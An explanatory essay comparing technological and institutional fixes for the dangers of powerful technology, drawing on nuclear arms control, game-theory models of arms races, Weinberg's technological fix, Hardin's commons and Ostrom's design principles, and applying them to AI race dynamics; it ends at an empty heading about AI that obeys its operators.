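# Technological fixes and institutional fixes for the risks of powerful technology

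## The problem: danger that comes from mistrust and competition

A powerful technology can be dangerous in itself, as when a reactor melts down or a virus leaks out of a laboratory. Danger also arises because the people and states that hold the technology distrust one another, compete, and cut corners to stay ahead. Governments have tried two kinds of remedy for this second source of danger. A technological fix is a device or technique meant to solve a social problem with little or no change in how people behave. According to Newberry's *Technological Fix*, the atomic physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in 1966. An institutional fix is a treaty, law, organisation or shared norm meant to change what people or states do.

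The United States applied both kinds of fix at once to its nuclear weapons in Western Europe. By the start of the 1960s it had placed bombs and warheads with NATO forces, including allied ones, and President John F. Kennedy worried about who might get hold of them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the fear was that an ally might seize a weapon or that there might be "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy stopped further deliveries until his officials had plans for a lock. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands. The main version was an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon from working without a preset number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner,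 estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

During the same years, the administration also sought treaties. The U.S. State Department's *List of Documents* includes a draft presidential letter from June 1961 on how to proceed in the test-ban and disarmament talks. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear weapons tests except those underground.

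The lock and the treaty address different dangers. The United States could install the lock without Soviet agreement, but the lock did not change the size of either arsenal or Soviet fear of the American one. A treaty can reduce the rivalry, but it does nothing about an unstable officer with access to a bomb. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or in battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had captured it. Existing safeguards already achieved the first, at least in part. Nobody could yet achieve the last, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock.

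Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the lock would barely change who had control. So even this very pure example of a device depended on a rule about who knows the code.

### Treaties, and the machines inside them

Most real regimes are mixtures like this. Treaties rely on satellites and seismometers, and devices rely on people following rules. It is therefore more useful to ask how much protection would remain without the device, and how much without the treaty.

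Arms control is an institutional fix in which rivals agree to limit weapons or their testing, deployment or use. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is keeping the agreement. National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to monitor from outside without the other side's help.

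Negotiators sometimes use such agreements to gain an advantage over a rival. The interwar naval treaties, for instance, held Japan to six tons of capital ships for every ten allowed to Britain or America. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes this aim from two others that negotiators have had: disarmament and stability (limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first).

The main nuclear, biological, chemical and ozone treaties, with their years of signature, require the following:

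- The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968), obliges states without nuclear weapons to stay without them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material, while five nuclear powers promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) held the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later one, until the United States withdrew in 2002.
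- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) required the same two states to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and ended in 2019.
- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) required both to cut their long-range nuclear forces to equal ceilings and to admit each other's inspectors.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) would forbid every nuclear test explosion, but too few of the necessary states have ratified it for it to enter into force.
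- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological and toxin weapons, and has no inspectorate.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) forbids making, holding or using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks under international inspection.
- The Montreal Protocol (1987) requires members to phase out, on a timetable, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

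### Four jobs for a device

Technology can help with this problem in several quite different ways, and people who argue over whether it can solve a political problem are often thinking of different ones.

A device can make a technology safer to hold, as Kennedy's locks did for nuclear weapons. Its main appeal is that one owner can install it alone, but it does little to reassure a rival. It may even lead to wider deployment. Kennedy, for example, had been holding back weapons from the allies until the locks were on their way.

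A technological fix can remove the reason to want a dangerous technology. If a harmless chemical cools a refrigerator as well as an ozone-destroying one does, a manufacturer gives up little by switching. This is harder with weapons, because a state often wants a weapon for the advantage it gives over a rival, and a substitute that gave the same advantage would create the same problem.

A device can defend against a dangerous technology, as a vaccine or a missile interceptor does, and some writers on AI hope for defences of this kind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about them because they would have to be good enough in every relevant domain at once, though it allows that they might avert some risks. An older worry is that a defence can look like preparation for an attack. A state that could stop the other side's missiles could strike first without fearing retaliation,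 so Cold War theorists of stability counted effective missile defence among the offensive systems.

Last, a device can make the technology's use visible to others. A satellite photograph lets a rival see a missile but doesn't make the missile less dangerous. Similarly, others could monitor AI developers' compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, or chips could issue cryptographically signed statements of what they have run, a technique called attestation. Visibility involves a transparency-security trade-off, because a state may have to show so much to prove its compliance that a rival gains a military advantage. This risk tends to be greater for dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses that an inspector may struggle to tell apart.

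### The security dilemma

Whether visibility would be enough depends on why states arm. States can arm even when none of them plans to attack. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the term to John Herz in 1950. In the classic treatment, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis compared states with householders. A householder can put bars on a window without alarming anyone but burglars, but Britain needed a navy to keep shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

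Jervis found an example of this thinking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, both would have spent a lot of money for little benefit. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

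Competition over AI may add a danger that railways did not have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people would raise the risk of war and push both countries to neglect safety, because careless development is faster. Both countries would have reason to fear the AI itself, and the loser would also have reason to fear the winner.

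### Two games

Two simple games show when better information would help states escape this danger. In each game, two states choose whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers represent only how much a state likes each outcome.

| The state | Its rival | Payoff to the state in the Stag Hunt | Payoff to the state in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
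| holds back | holds back | 4 | 4 |
| arms | holds back | 3 | 5 |
| arms | arms | 2 | 2 |
| holds back | arms | 0 | 0 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them stay at their posts and who each settle for a rabbit if they suspect that somebody else will run after one. Mutual restraint is everyone's favourite outcome. Call *p* the probability, in the state's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Then:

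- holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that gives its rival even odds of restraint expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from arming, so it arms, although neither side wants the result. At *p* = 0.8 the figures are 3.2 and 2.8 and it holds back. Nothing about the weapons has changed between these two cases. A satellite, an inspector or a credible record could supply the missing confidence, and this is why Jervis thought that inspection could ease the dilemma where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. (He added that even perfect inspection cannot tell a state what its rival will want in ten years.)

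The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If holding back while the rival arms is worth 1 instead of 0, because the state can survive being cheated, the required confidence falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Some American analysts reasoned this way around 1960 when they argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a Soviet Union that could survive an attack would have less reason to be jumpy.

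In the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects must each decide whether to inform on the other, the only change is that arming alone is now worth 5. Holding back is still worth 4*p*, while arming is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Arming is therefore better by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot exceed 1. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back arms, because it gets 5 instead of 4. A perfect satellite picture does not change this by itself, and it might even show a state that it can cheat safely.

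Punishment changes this. Suppose that other states catch a lone cheat with probability *d* and then impose a loss of *F*. The average payoff from cheating on a trusted partner is then 5 − *dF*, which is less than the 4 from cooperating only if *dF* is greater than 1. Deterrence therefore requires both detection and a penalty. With a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, the average payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 3, which restores the Stag Hunt and its two-thirds threshold.

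If the two states meet repeatedly, the victim can impose the penalty without a court by no longer cooperating. The cheat then gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so with these numbers cheating leaves it worse off on average when the chance of another round is above one in three. But the victim has to notice the cheating, and there have to be later rounds, which there would not be if a weapon settled the whole contest in one move.

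### Which game are states playing?

For AI, the disagreement is largely about the payoff for going ahead alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a Stag Hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the winner would risk war with its rivals, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. In the paper's illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 1/9. The paper therefore concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

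That conclusion depends heavily on the figures. In another example from the same paper, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese success an equal disaster. In this case America builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the example leaves out the war and the damage at home. Still, a rough check on Chinese restraint is enough if the required confidence is 11%, but 90% requires a very good one.

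Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, model a race in which the kind of game two states play depends on what they believe. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the perceived severity of that catastrophe varies. When the perceived severity is low and the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is higher, the game can become one of trust, and when it is very high, both states pause out of self-interest. The model also has a case in which the leader pauses and the state behind races. If this is right, evidence about the technology could matter as much as evidence about the rival, because it changes the payoffs as well as the odds. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived severity is rising and cite, among other things, open letters and opinion polls, which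 are weak evidence of what a government would do under pressure.

Countries can also be mistaken about what their rivals are doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The tables above, for example, give both sides the same payoffs, but real rivals rarely stand to gain or lose equally. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt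 to make American dominance permanent. They hold that the NPT became possible only later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If so, the two arsenals had changed the payoffs before diplomats wrote the treaty.

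## The case for engineering around the social problem

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had grown out of the American atomic bomb project. He believed that the two nuclear arsenals had changed the payoffs before anyone wrote a treaty, so engineers had done part of the diplomats' work. He thought the lesson was general. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), he asked how far governments could turn social problems into technical ones and so avoid having to change people's minds.

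Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. To solve it directly, a government must persuade or force them to change, usually by giving up something they want now for a later benefit to everyone. He thought this was slow and frustrating. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple. Engineers can also judge fairly easily whether a rocket or a reactor is feasible, whereas nobody can say for certain when a city has been renewed. He therefore proposed looking for devices that would either remove a social problem without changing people's attitudes or alter the problem enough to make it easier to solve.

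Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, finds that Weinberg sometimes presented technological fixes as a way to buy time for social methods and at other times, much more ambitiously, as a replacement for social science altogether.

The idea of a technological fix is older than the term, which Johnston dates to 1965. Howard Scott led the American technocrats, who from the 1920s wanted engineers to run the government. He liked to tell a story about electric streetcars, whose passengers crowded onto the outside platforms, fell off and got hurt. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop them. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, quotes Scott as saying that "the engineers solved it easily" by building cars without platforms.

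Weinberg's own starting point was the week of riots in Watts, Los Angeles, set off by harsh police treatment of a Black motorist in August 1965. Two days after the riots ended, he wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest air conditioners for slum housing, because riots seemed to happen in hot weather. He soon estimated that this would cost $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He admitted that the idea was superficial and "possibly heartless", but he hoped it would keep the peace long enough for deeper changes to take effect.

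### What became of his examples

Weinberg's boldest example was war. He argued that Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, may have supplied the nearest thing to a quick fix for it. In his view, the bomb had made a large war so plainly suicidal that even leaders with bad motives would avoid one, though it had made nobody more tolerant. He knew that this sounded hollow while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. In 1993, with the Cold War over, he felt vindicated and credited the hydrogen bomb with the outcome. The two sides did avoid a nuclear war, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the bomb, because they also signed treaties and there is no similar conflict to compare. Weinberg later came to doubt that fear would be enough. According to Johnston, he suggested that only a public reverence for Hiroshima, as an almost mystical event, could prevent future nuclear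 wars, which would mean relying on a norm.

Weinberg called the intra-uterine device, or IUD, probably the most important new fix. A woman has to accept an IUD only once, whereas taking the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day. Someone who remembers a daily pill 99.9% of the time has only about a 69% chance (0.999 to the power of 365) of getting through a year without missing one. Weinberg had high hopes for the IUD in India, but sterilisation became the main method there. Sterilisation also takes a single decision, so his reasoning about motivation held up better than his choice of device. But a method that needs a person's consent only once is also easier to impose, and in the 1970s Indian officials put heavy pressure on people to be sterilised.

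The forecast about water was more clearly wrong. Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge nuclear plants producing both electricity and fresh water would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He expected the water eventually to cost less than ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming, and he estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough capacity to feed more than ten million additional people each year. He also reasoned that if Israel had such a plant in reserve, Arab states would have less reason to wreck its scheme for using the River Jordan.

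The Johnson administration did not pursue the plan. The Soviet Union, and later Japan and India, built only small nuclear desalting plants. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner whose books had impressed Weinberg, objected that earlier projects on this scale had failed because their planners neglected laws, customs, education and management.

Weinberg's best example is cars. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, had argued that a safer car would reduce deaths sooner than a campaign to make people drive carefully. Wunsch (2021), in *Book Review*, puts the American death rate per mile driven at 7% of what it was in 1923, and credits safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better roads. He adds that legislators had to require seat belts, air bags, speed limits and inspections, and that somebody had to win over the public first. The 7% figure doesn't separate the effect of the devices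 from that of the laws. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, also gave a counterexample, estimating that the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States had introduced to save fuel, was probably saving 10,000 lives a year. He allowed that this might make the limit a good idea anyway, but pointed out that a more efficient car would save the fuel without slowing drivers down.

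In 1975, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer argued that fixes like safer cars and polio vaccine do well because they fit values people already hold. Almost all drivers want to avoid dying in a crash, and a safer car helps them do that. Burns and Studer considered poverty much harder to solve because it depends on the structure of a society and on how people compare themselves with others.

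### Buying time

Weinberg conceded most of what his critics said. He wrote in 1966 that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He also called them "metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them. He thought the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was metastable in the short term because an aggressor still had a large advantage, and in the long term because poor countries would not accept their position for ever. His remedies were more technology: civil defence for the first danger and cheap nuclear energy for the second. Still, he wrote, "Technology will never replace social engineering." It could give the social engineer more options and, above all, more time.

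The time gained by a technological fix is useful only if people use it to work on the underlying problem. Air conditioners that kept Watts quiet for five summers would have been worth having if the city had spent those summers on policing and jobs. But the quiet might equally have removed the pressure on the city to do anything. Weinberg's argument depends on the first outcome being common, and he gave little evidence that it is.

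By 1978 Weinberg was looking for institutions that could last. One estimate put the chance of a meltdown in a common type of reactor at 1 in 20,000 a year. That implies one meltdown every 200 years with 100 reactors, which he thought acceptable, and one every two years with 10,000. Engineers could keep improving the reactors, but he also wanted to concentrate them on a few permanent sites, under a professional corps like the one that had maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

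He distinguished more sharply between technical and institutional fixes for nuclear weapons. Engineers could make reactor fuel hard to turn into a bomb, for example by mixing in a highly radioactive contaminant. He thought such measures would probably defeat groups that tried to steal the fuel, but that stopping the spread of weapons to states would also take political and institutional inventions. The distinction makes sense because a thief has to use the fuel more or less as he finds it, while a government can build a plant to purify it.

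### Defence first

Today, supporters of Weinberg's view apply it mostly to AI and engineered disease. They favour differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. If the protection comes early enough, they don't have to stop anyone from building the dangerous ones. A country that could produce a new vaccine within weeks, for instance, would have less to fear from an engineered virus, whoever made it.

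Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has made a political argument for this idea. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin objected to plans from both sides of the AI debate that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted by the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained). He calls his alternative d/acc, where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration.

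Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes the aim as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and that where it is hard they are likely to fall into a war of all against all and then into rule by the strongest. Buterin (2024), in *The d/acc Vision*, introduced a summit on the subject whose programme included defence against disease, cryptographic security, and "public epistemics", meaning ways for a society to work out what is true.

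The Stag Hunt shows how easier defence could reduce the need for trust. Let *s* be what a state gets if it holds back while its rival arms, and leave the other payoffs as they were. Holding back is at least as good as arming when

4*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which, for *s* up to 2, means *p* ≥ (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*). Raising *s* from 0 to 1.5 cuts the required confidence from the earlier two-thirds to one-third. With *s* at 2, being cheated is no worse than an arms race, and the state can hold back without any confidence in its rival.

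This is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even with *s* at 2, a state still gets 5 by arming alone against 4 for mutual restraint, so it arms if it thinks its rival might hold back. If the rival has defences that reduce the reward for arming alone from 5 to 3, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. This is a good argument for spreading defences widely, but it assumes that nobody can use them as cover for an attack, which is less likely to hold for missile interceptors than for vaccines.

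Other proposals would use attestation by chips to let rivals check each other without having to trust each other. The news site Coinlive reports that Buterin's 2025 essay proposes a related idea, a global "soft pause" mechanism in industrial-scale AI hardware, together with legal liability for people who develop, deploy and use AI. Liability is an institutional fix, and a global pause would need one too, because someone would have to decide when to start it.

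### Will smarter machines coordinate for us?

Some supporters expect AI itself to make cooperation easier. The modest version of this claim is that AI can make up for people's limited attention. Reformers have designed many new ways for large groups to make decisions, such as quadratic funding, which adds public money to private donations in a way that favours projects with many small donors. These schemes often require more reading and judging than people have time for. According to an unsigned summary on the website Erdscribe, Buterin thinks language models remove this limit because they can extend human judgement to far more decisions.

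Others go much further and argue that people could solve most coordination failures if they were smarter and more competent, so systems far more capable than humans will not face these problems in their present form. If so, today's institutional difficulties may last only a few decades, and the urgent work would be the technical task of making sure that those systems stay under control or share human aims.

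Many bargains fail because nobody finds terms that both sides would accept, and a tireless, well-informed negotiator might find them. That could be enough in a Stag Hunt. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both states already understand the situation and arm anyway, and a more intelligent adviser to each might just help it cheat. Such advisers might also devise penalties or guarantees that change the game, but both governments would still have to accept them.

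A bigger difficulty is that the help arrives only after someone has built very capable AI, and the race to build it is one of the dangers that people want coordination to prevent. The claim is most persuasive if moderately capable systems can help with bargaining well before the dangerous ones exist, which would itself be a case of differential technology development.

### People who do not cooperate

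The strongest general reason to prefer devices is that they work even when people do not cooperate. Scott's streetcar protected the passenger who would have ignored a warning sign. Weinberg wanted cars that would prevent injuries even when people drove drunk. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a penalty deters only people who fear it, but a vaccine works even against a virus released by someone whom neither would have stopped. This is a very large advantage in dealing with terrorism and with accidents caused by careless people.

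The advantage of a technological fix is smaller against a capable opponent. An army will look for a way around almost any obstacle, while a drunk driver isn't trying to defeat the air bag. Early in 1967 Weinberg suggested to the Defense Department that it build a wall between North and South Vietnam. A month later, after consulting colleagues, he called the notion "very amateurish", as Johnston recounts.

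Critics also object that somebody must still decide to adopt the device. Weinberg accepted this. His reply, which follows from his original argument, is that adopting a device takes fewer decisions, by fewer people, than changing behavior does. To put seat belts in cars, American reformers had to get legislators and a small number of manufacturers to act, whereas achieving the same result through better driving would have required permanently changing the habits of millions of people. But a few people can also refuse, as happened with nuclear desalination, which needed the support of one government and didn't get it.

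Much depends on whether those few would benefit from adopting the device even if no one else did. A government can lock its own warheads or stockpile a vaccine and be better off whatever its rival does. A chip that reports on its owner is different, because each government would want the other to install it first. The rivals whose mistrust made the chip necessary would have to reach an agreement before they could use it.

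Leaving the decision to a few people also gives them power over everyone else. Weinberg himself observed that nuclear energy seemed to do best under elitist political systems. Buterin's decentralised version avoids some of this, but it brings back the many separate decisions that Weinberg wanted to escape. Engineers and investors have to keep choosing protective projects, even when other products pay better. One start-up programme, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has advertised, tries to influence that choice with money. It pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a defensive technology to build, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in the company.

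## The case that only institutions and norms can solve it

The United States had spent more than a decade building defences against nuclear attack before Weinberg wrote about technological fixes. Wiesner and York (1964), in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, concluded that the effort could not succeed. They wrote that both sides in the arms race had steadily gained military power and lost security, and that "this dilemma has no technical solution". Jerome Wiesner had estimated the cost of the warhead locks for Kennedy, and Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and had then run research and engineering at the Pentagon.

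They measured security by the number of Americans a Soviet attack could kill. The number was in the millions in the early 1950s, in the tens of millions later in the decade, and about 100 million by 1964. American air defences would have lowered these figures without changing the trend. They thought the Soviet Union's position was similar but much worse.

### Why the defences failed

In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down about 10% of the attacking force on each raid. At that rate, a bomber lasted about ten raids on average, too few to cripple a country with ordinary explosives. By 1964, an attacker could have ten nuclear missiles for every important target, so even if the defence stopped nine of them, the tenth would destroy the target.

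Wiesner and York give a formula for the chance of destroying a target such as a city, where *N* is the number of missiles and *r* is the chance that each one works:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

The same formula can describe a defence if *r* is the chance that a missile gets past it. If a defence stops 90% of missiles, *r* is 0.1, and ten missiles have about a 65% chance of destroying the target. A defence that stops 99% cuts that chance to about 10%, and the attacker would need 105 missiles to get back to 65%. The argument therefore depends on how cheaply an attacker can get around a defence.

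Wiesner and York thought that overcoming a defence was cheap, and that the defenders would always start late. Nobody can design a defence before learning something about the weapon it has to stop, and a system that takes a decade to build cannot stay secret. Their first example was Sage, a network of radars, computers and interceptors planned in the early 1950s to stop bombers. By the time it was due to be ready, the Soviet Union also had missiles, which could destroy Sage's few vital centres and let the bombers through. Their second example was Nike-Zeus, which was supposed to protect 50 to 70 large cities from intercontinental missiles by shooting down warheads one at a time. Weapons designers responded with decoys and with rockets that each released several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned the system.

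Work on defence also produced better ways to attack. Even fallout shelters could make things worse, because Soviet planners would have to treat a large shelter programme as a sign that the United States was preparing to strike first. Americans would then want stronger shelters, and eventually shelters to live and work in, since a 15-minute warning was too short to get everyone inside.

Wiesner and York had a political interest. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in the 1964 election, was accusing the government of failing to develop new weapons. A *Washington Post* report, reprinted with their article in the CIA's *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), describes Wiesner as a founding member of a scientists' group that supported President Johnson. Their history of Sage and Nike-Zeus doesn't depend on their politics, but their measure of security is open to question because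 it counts the deaths a war would cause without considering how likely war is. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack fell from 2% to 0.05% while the possible toll rose from 5 million to 100 million. The expected loss would fall from 100,000 lives a year to 50,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but Weinberg believed the hydrogen bomb had roughly this effect.

Wiesner and York also accepted that some technical measures worked. A country could protect its ability to retaliate by hardening its missile silos, hiding missiles in submarines or building more of them, but it couldn't protect its people. To do that, they wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, with inspection that would build enough mutual confidence for disarmament. They warned against looking for solutions in science and technology "only", and their own proposal would have needed instruments to detect forbidden tests.

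### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) took the phrase "no technical solution" from Wiesner and York and applied it to a much larger class of problems. He defined a technical solution as one that needs a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in people's values, which is very close to Weinberg's idea of a technological fix. His first example of a problem without a technical solution was how to win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who plays perfectly. A player can win only by abandoning the game, for instance by hitting the opponent over the head. Hardin set aside the question of whether Wiesner and York were right about the arms race, so his essay adds no evidence on that point.

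Garrett Hardin's main example is a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the loss of grass. Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 1 but causes a loss of 3, split equally among the ten. The owner's share of the loss is 0.3, so he gains 0.7 by adding the cow. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3, and ends up 2 worse off. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. A better breed of grass would delay the damage, but each herdsman would still have the same reason to add another cow.

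Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience. He thought that someone asked to hold back for the common good also hears that others will think him a simpleton if he does. People who ignore the appeal also do better than those who respond to it. His alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in which most of the people affected accept a rule that binds them all, as with taxes, parking meters and laws against robbing banks.

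Hardin applied this to population growth, where his prediction was wrong. He argued that no technical solution could prevent the misery of overpopulation and that people would have to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked. Since then, the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to well under three, in many countries without coercion. Contraceptives, schooling, higher incomes and a wish for smaller families all helped. This wasn't a purely technical solution by Hardin's definition, because people's values changed too, but it shows that a problem can look like a trap because someone assumed that people's wants wouldn't change.

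### Crowe's reply

A problem with no technical solution may have no political one either. In *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* (1969), the political scientist Beryl Crowe argued that Hardin had left the hard problems to politics without asking whether politics could solve them. According to Crowe, Hardin's proposal assumed that people would agree on how to weigh different goods against each other, that coercion would work, and that the officials in charge would protect the commons.

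Crowe doubted all three. He thought that Americans no longer shared enough values to compromise, and that the wars in Algeria and Vietnam had shown that a state could not sustain coercion against active resistance from about 10% of its people. Regulation tended to follow a pattern in which a public outcry led to a new agency, the public relaxed, and the regulated industries steadily pressured the agency until it served them. Eventually the agency even recruited its staff from those industries.

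He wrote this at a time of riots and war, and he was too gloomy about his own country. In 1970 Congress passed a Clean Air Act that forced large cuts in pollution from cars and factories. But his first two doubts are much harder to dismiss when the parties are rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what a good society was, and no government held a monopoly on force over both of them. Hardin's parking meters depend on such a government, because they work only if a driver who refuses to pay the fine eventually has to deal with the police.

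### Ostrom's answer

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, challenged both Hardin's pessimism about users and Crowe's about politics. She studied people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, and found that many of them avoid ruin without selling the resource or calling in the state.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a case almost identical to Hardin's pasture. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half the fine. Neighbours could easily see how many cows a family had in its barn in January, so cheating was hard to hide.

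In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reported experiments in which people shared a resource and could each earn more by overusing it. When they could talk to each other, they took less and earned more in total, though standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement makes no difference. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests in many countries also gave her reason to reject the view that governments always manage resources better than the users do.

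By comparing arrangements that lasted with ones that failed, Ostrom arrived at eight design principles, which the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarises:

1. **Boundaries.** The rules say who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Proportionality.** What a user may take fits local conditions and the labour, materials or money that the user contributes.
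3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. **Monitoring.** Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious breaches bring larger ones.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
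7. **Recognition.** Outside authorities let the users make their own rules.
8. **Nesting.** In large systems, small groups manage their own parts within larger organisations.

Successful cases tend to share these features, but adopting them does not guarantee success. A village whose people already trust each other may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to protect its pasture.

### Do the principles work for rival states?

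McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1992) that findings from small communities apply to international cooperation, mainly because the underlying logic is the same. States, like the villagers of Törbel, have to make and enforce rules for themselves. It is encouraging that the villagers managed this for centuries with little help from higher authorities.

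Other work on the commons is more cautious. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, wrote that global resources and the risks of emerging technologies differ from the local cases behind Ostrom's principles in several important ways. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons*, wrote that some of the most difficult challenges involve resources that depend on international cooperation, such as shared river basins and large marine ecosystems.

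Several of the principles carry over fairly well. States that negotiate a treaty choose their own rules, can set up a body to settle disputes, and can watch each other with satellites. Clear boundaries are harder to establish. Everyone in Törbel knew which families could use the pasture, but the list of companies and governments able to build a dangerous AI system may grow as the cost falls.

Graduated sanctions are a more serious difficulty. A farmer who takes water out of turn for one night does his neighbours little harm, so they can give him a small fine and see whether he stops. If a state secretly builds a decisive weapon, its rivals may not be able to stop it later. How much this matters depends on how much a state gains from a single breach. A few extra missiles gain it little when it and its rival already have thousands of warheads each, but the first bomb in a region where nobody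 else has one gains it much more.

Villagers also all want the grass to survive, and a neighbour's healthy cow doesn't threaten them. A state may want its rival to become weaker, which makes an arrangement that benefits both equally less appealing. Ostrom's results are therefore most useful where rivals both want to avoid the same danger, such as an accidental war or an AI system that nobody can control. They are much less useful for working out how to stop a state that expects to win.

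### Is an AI that obeys its operators safe?

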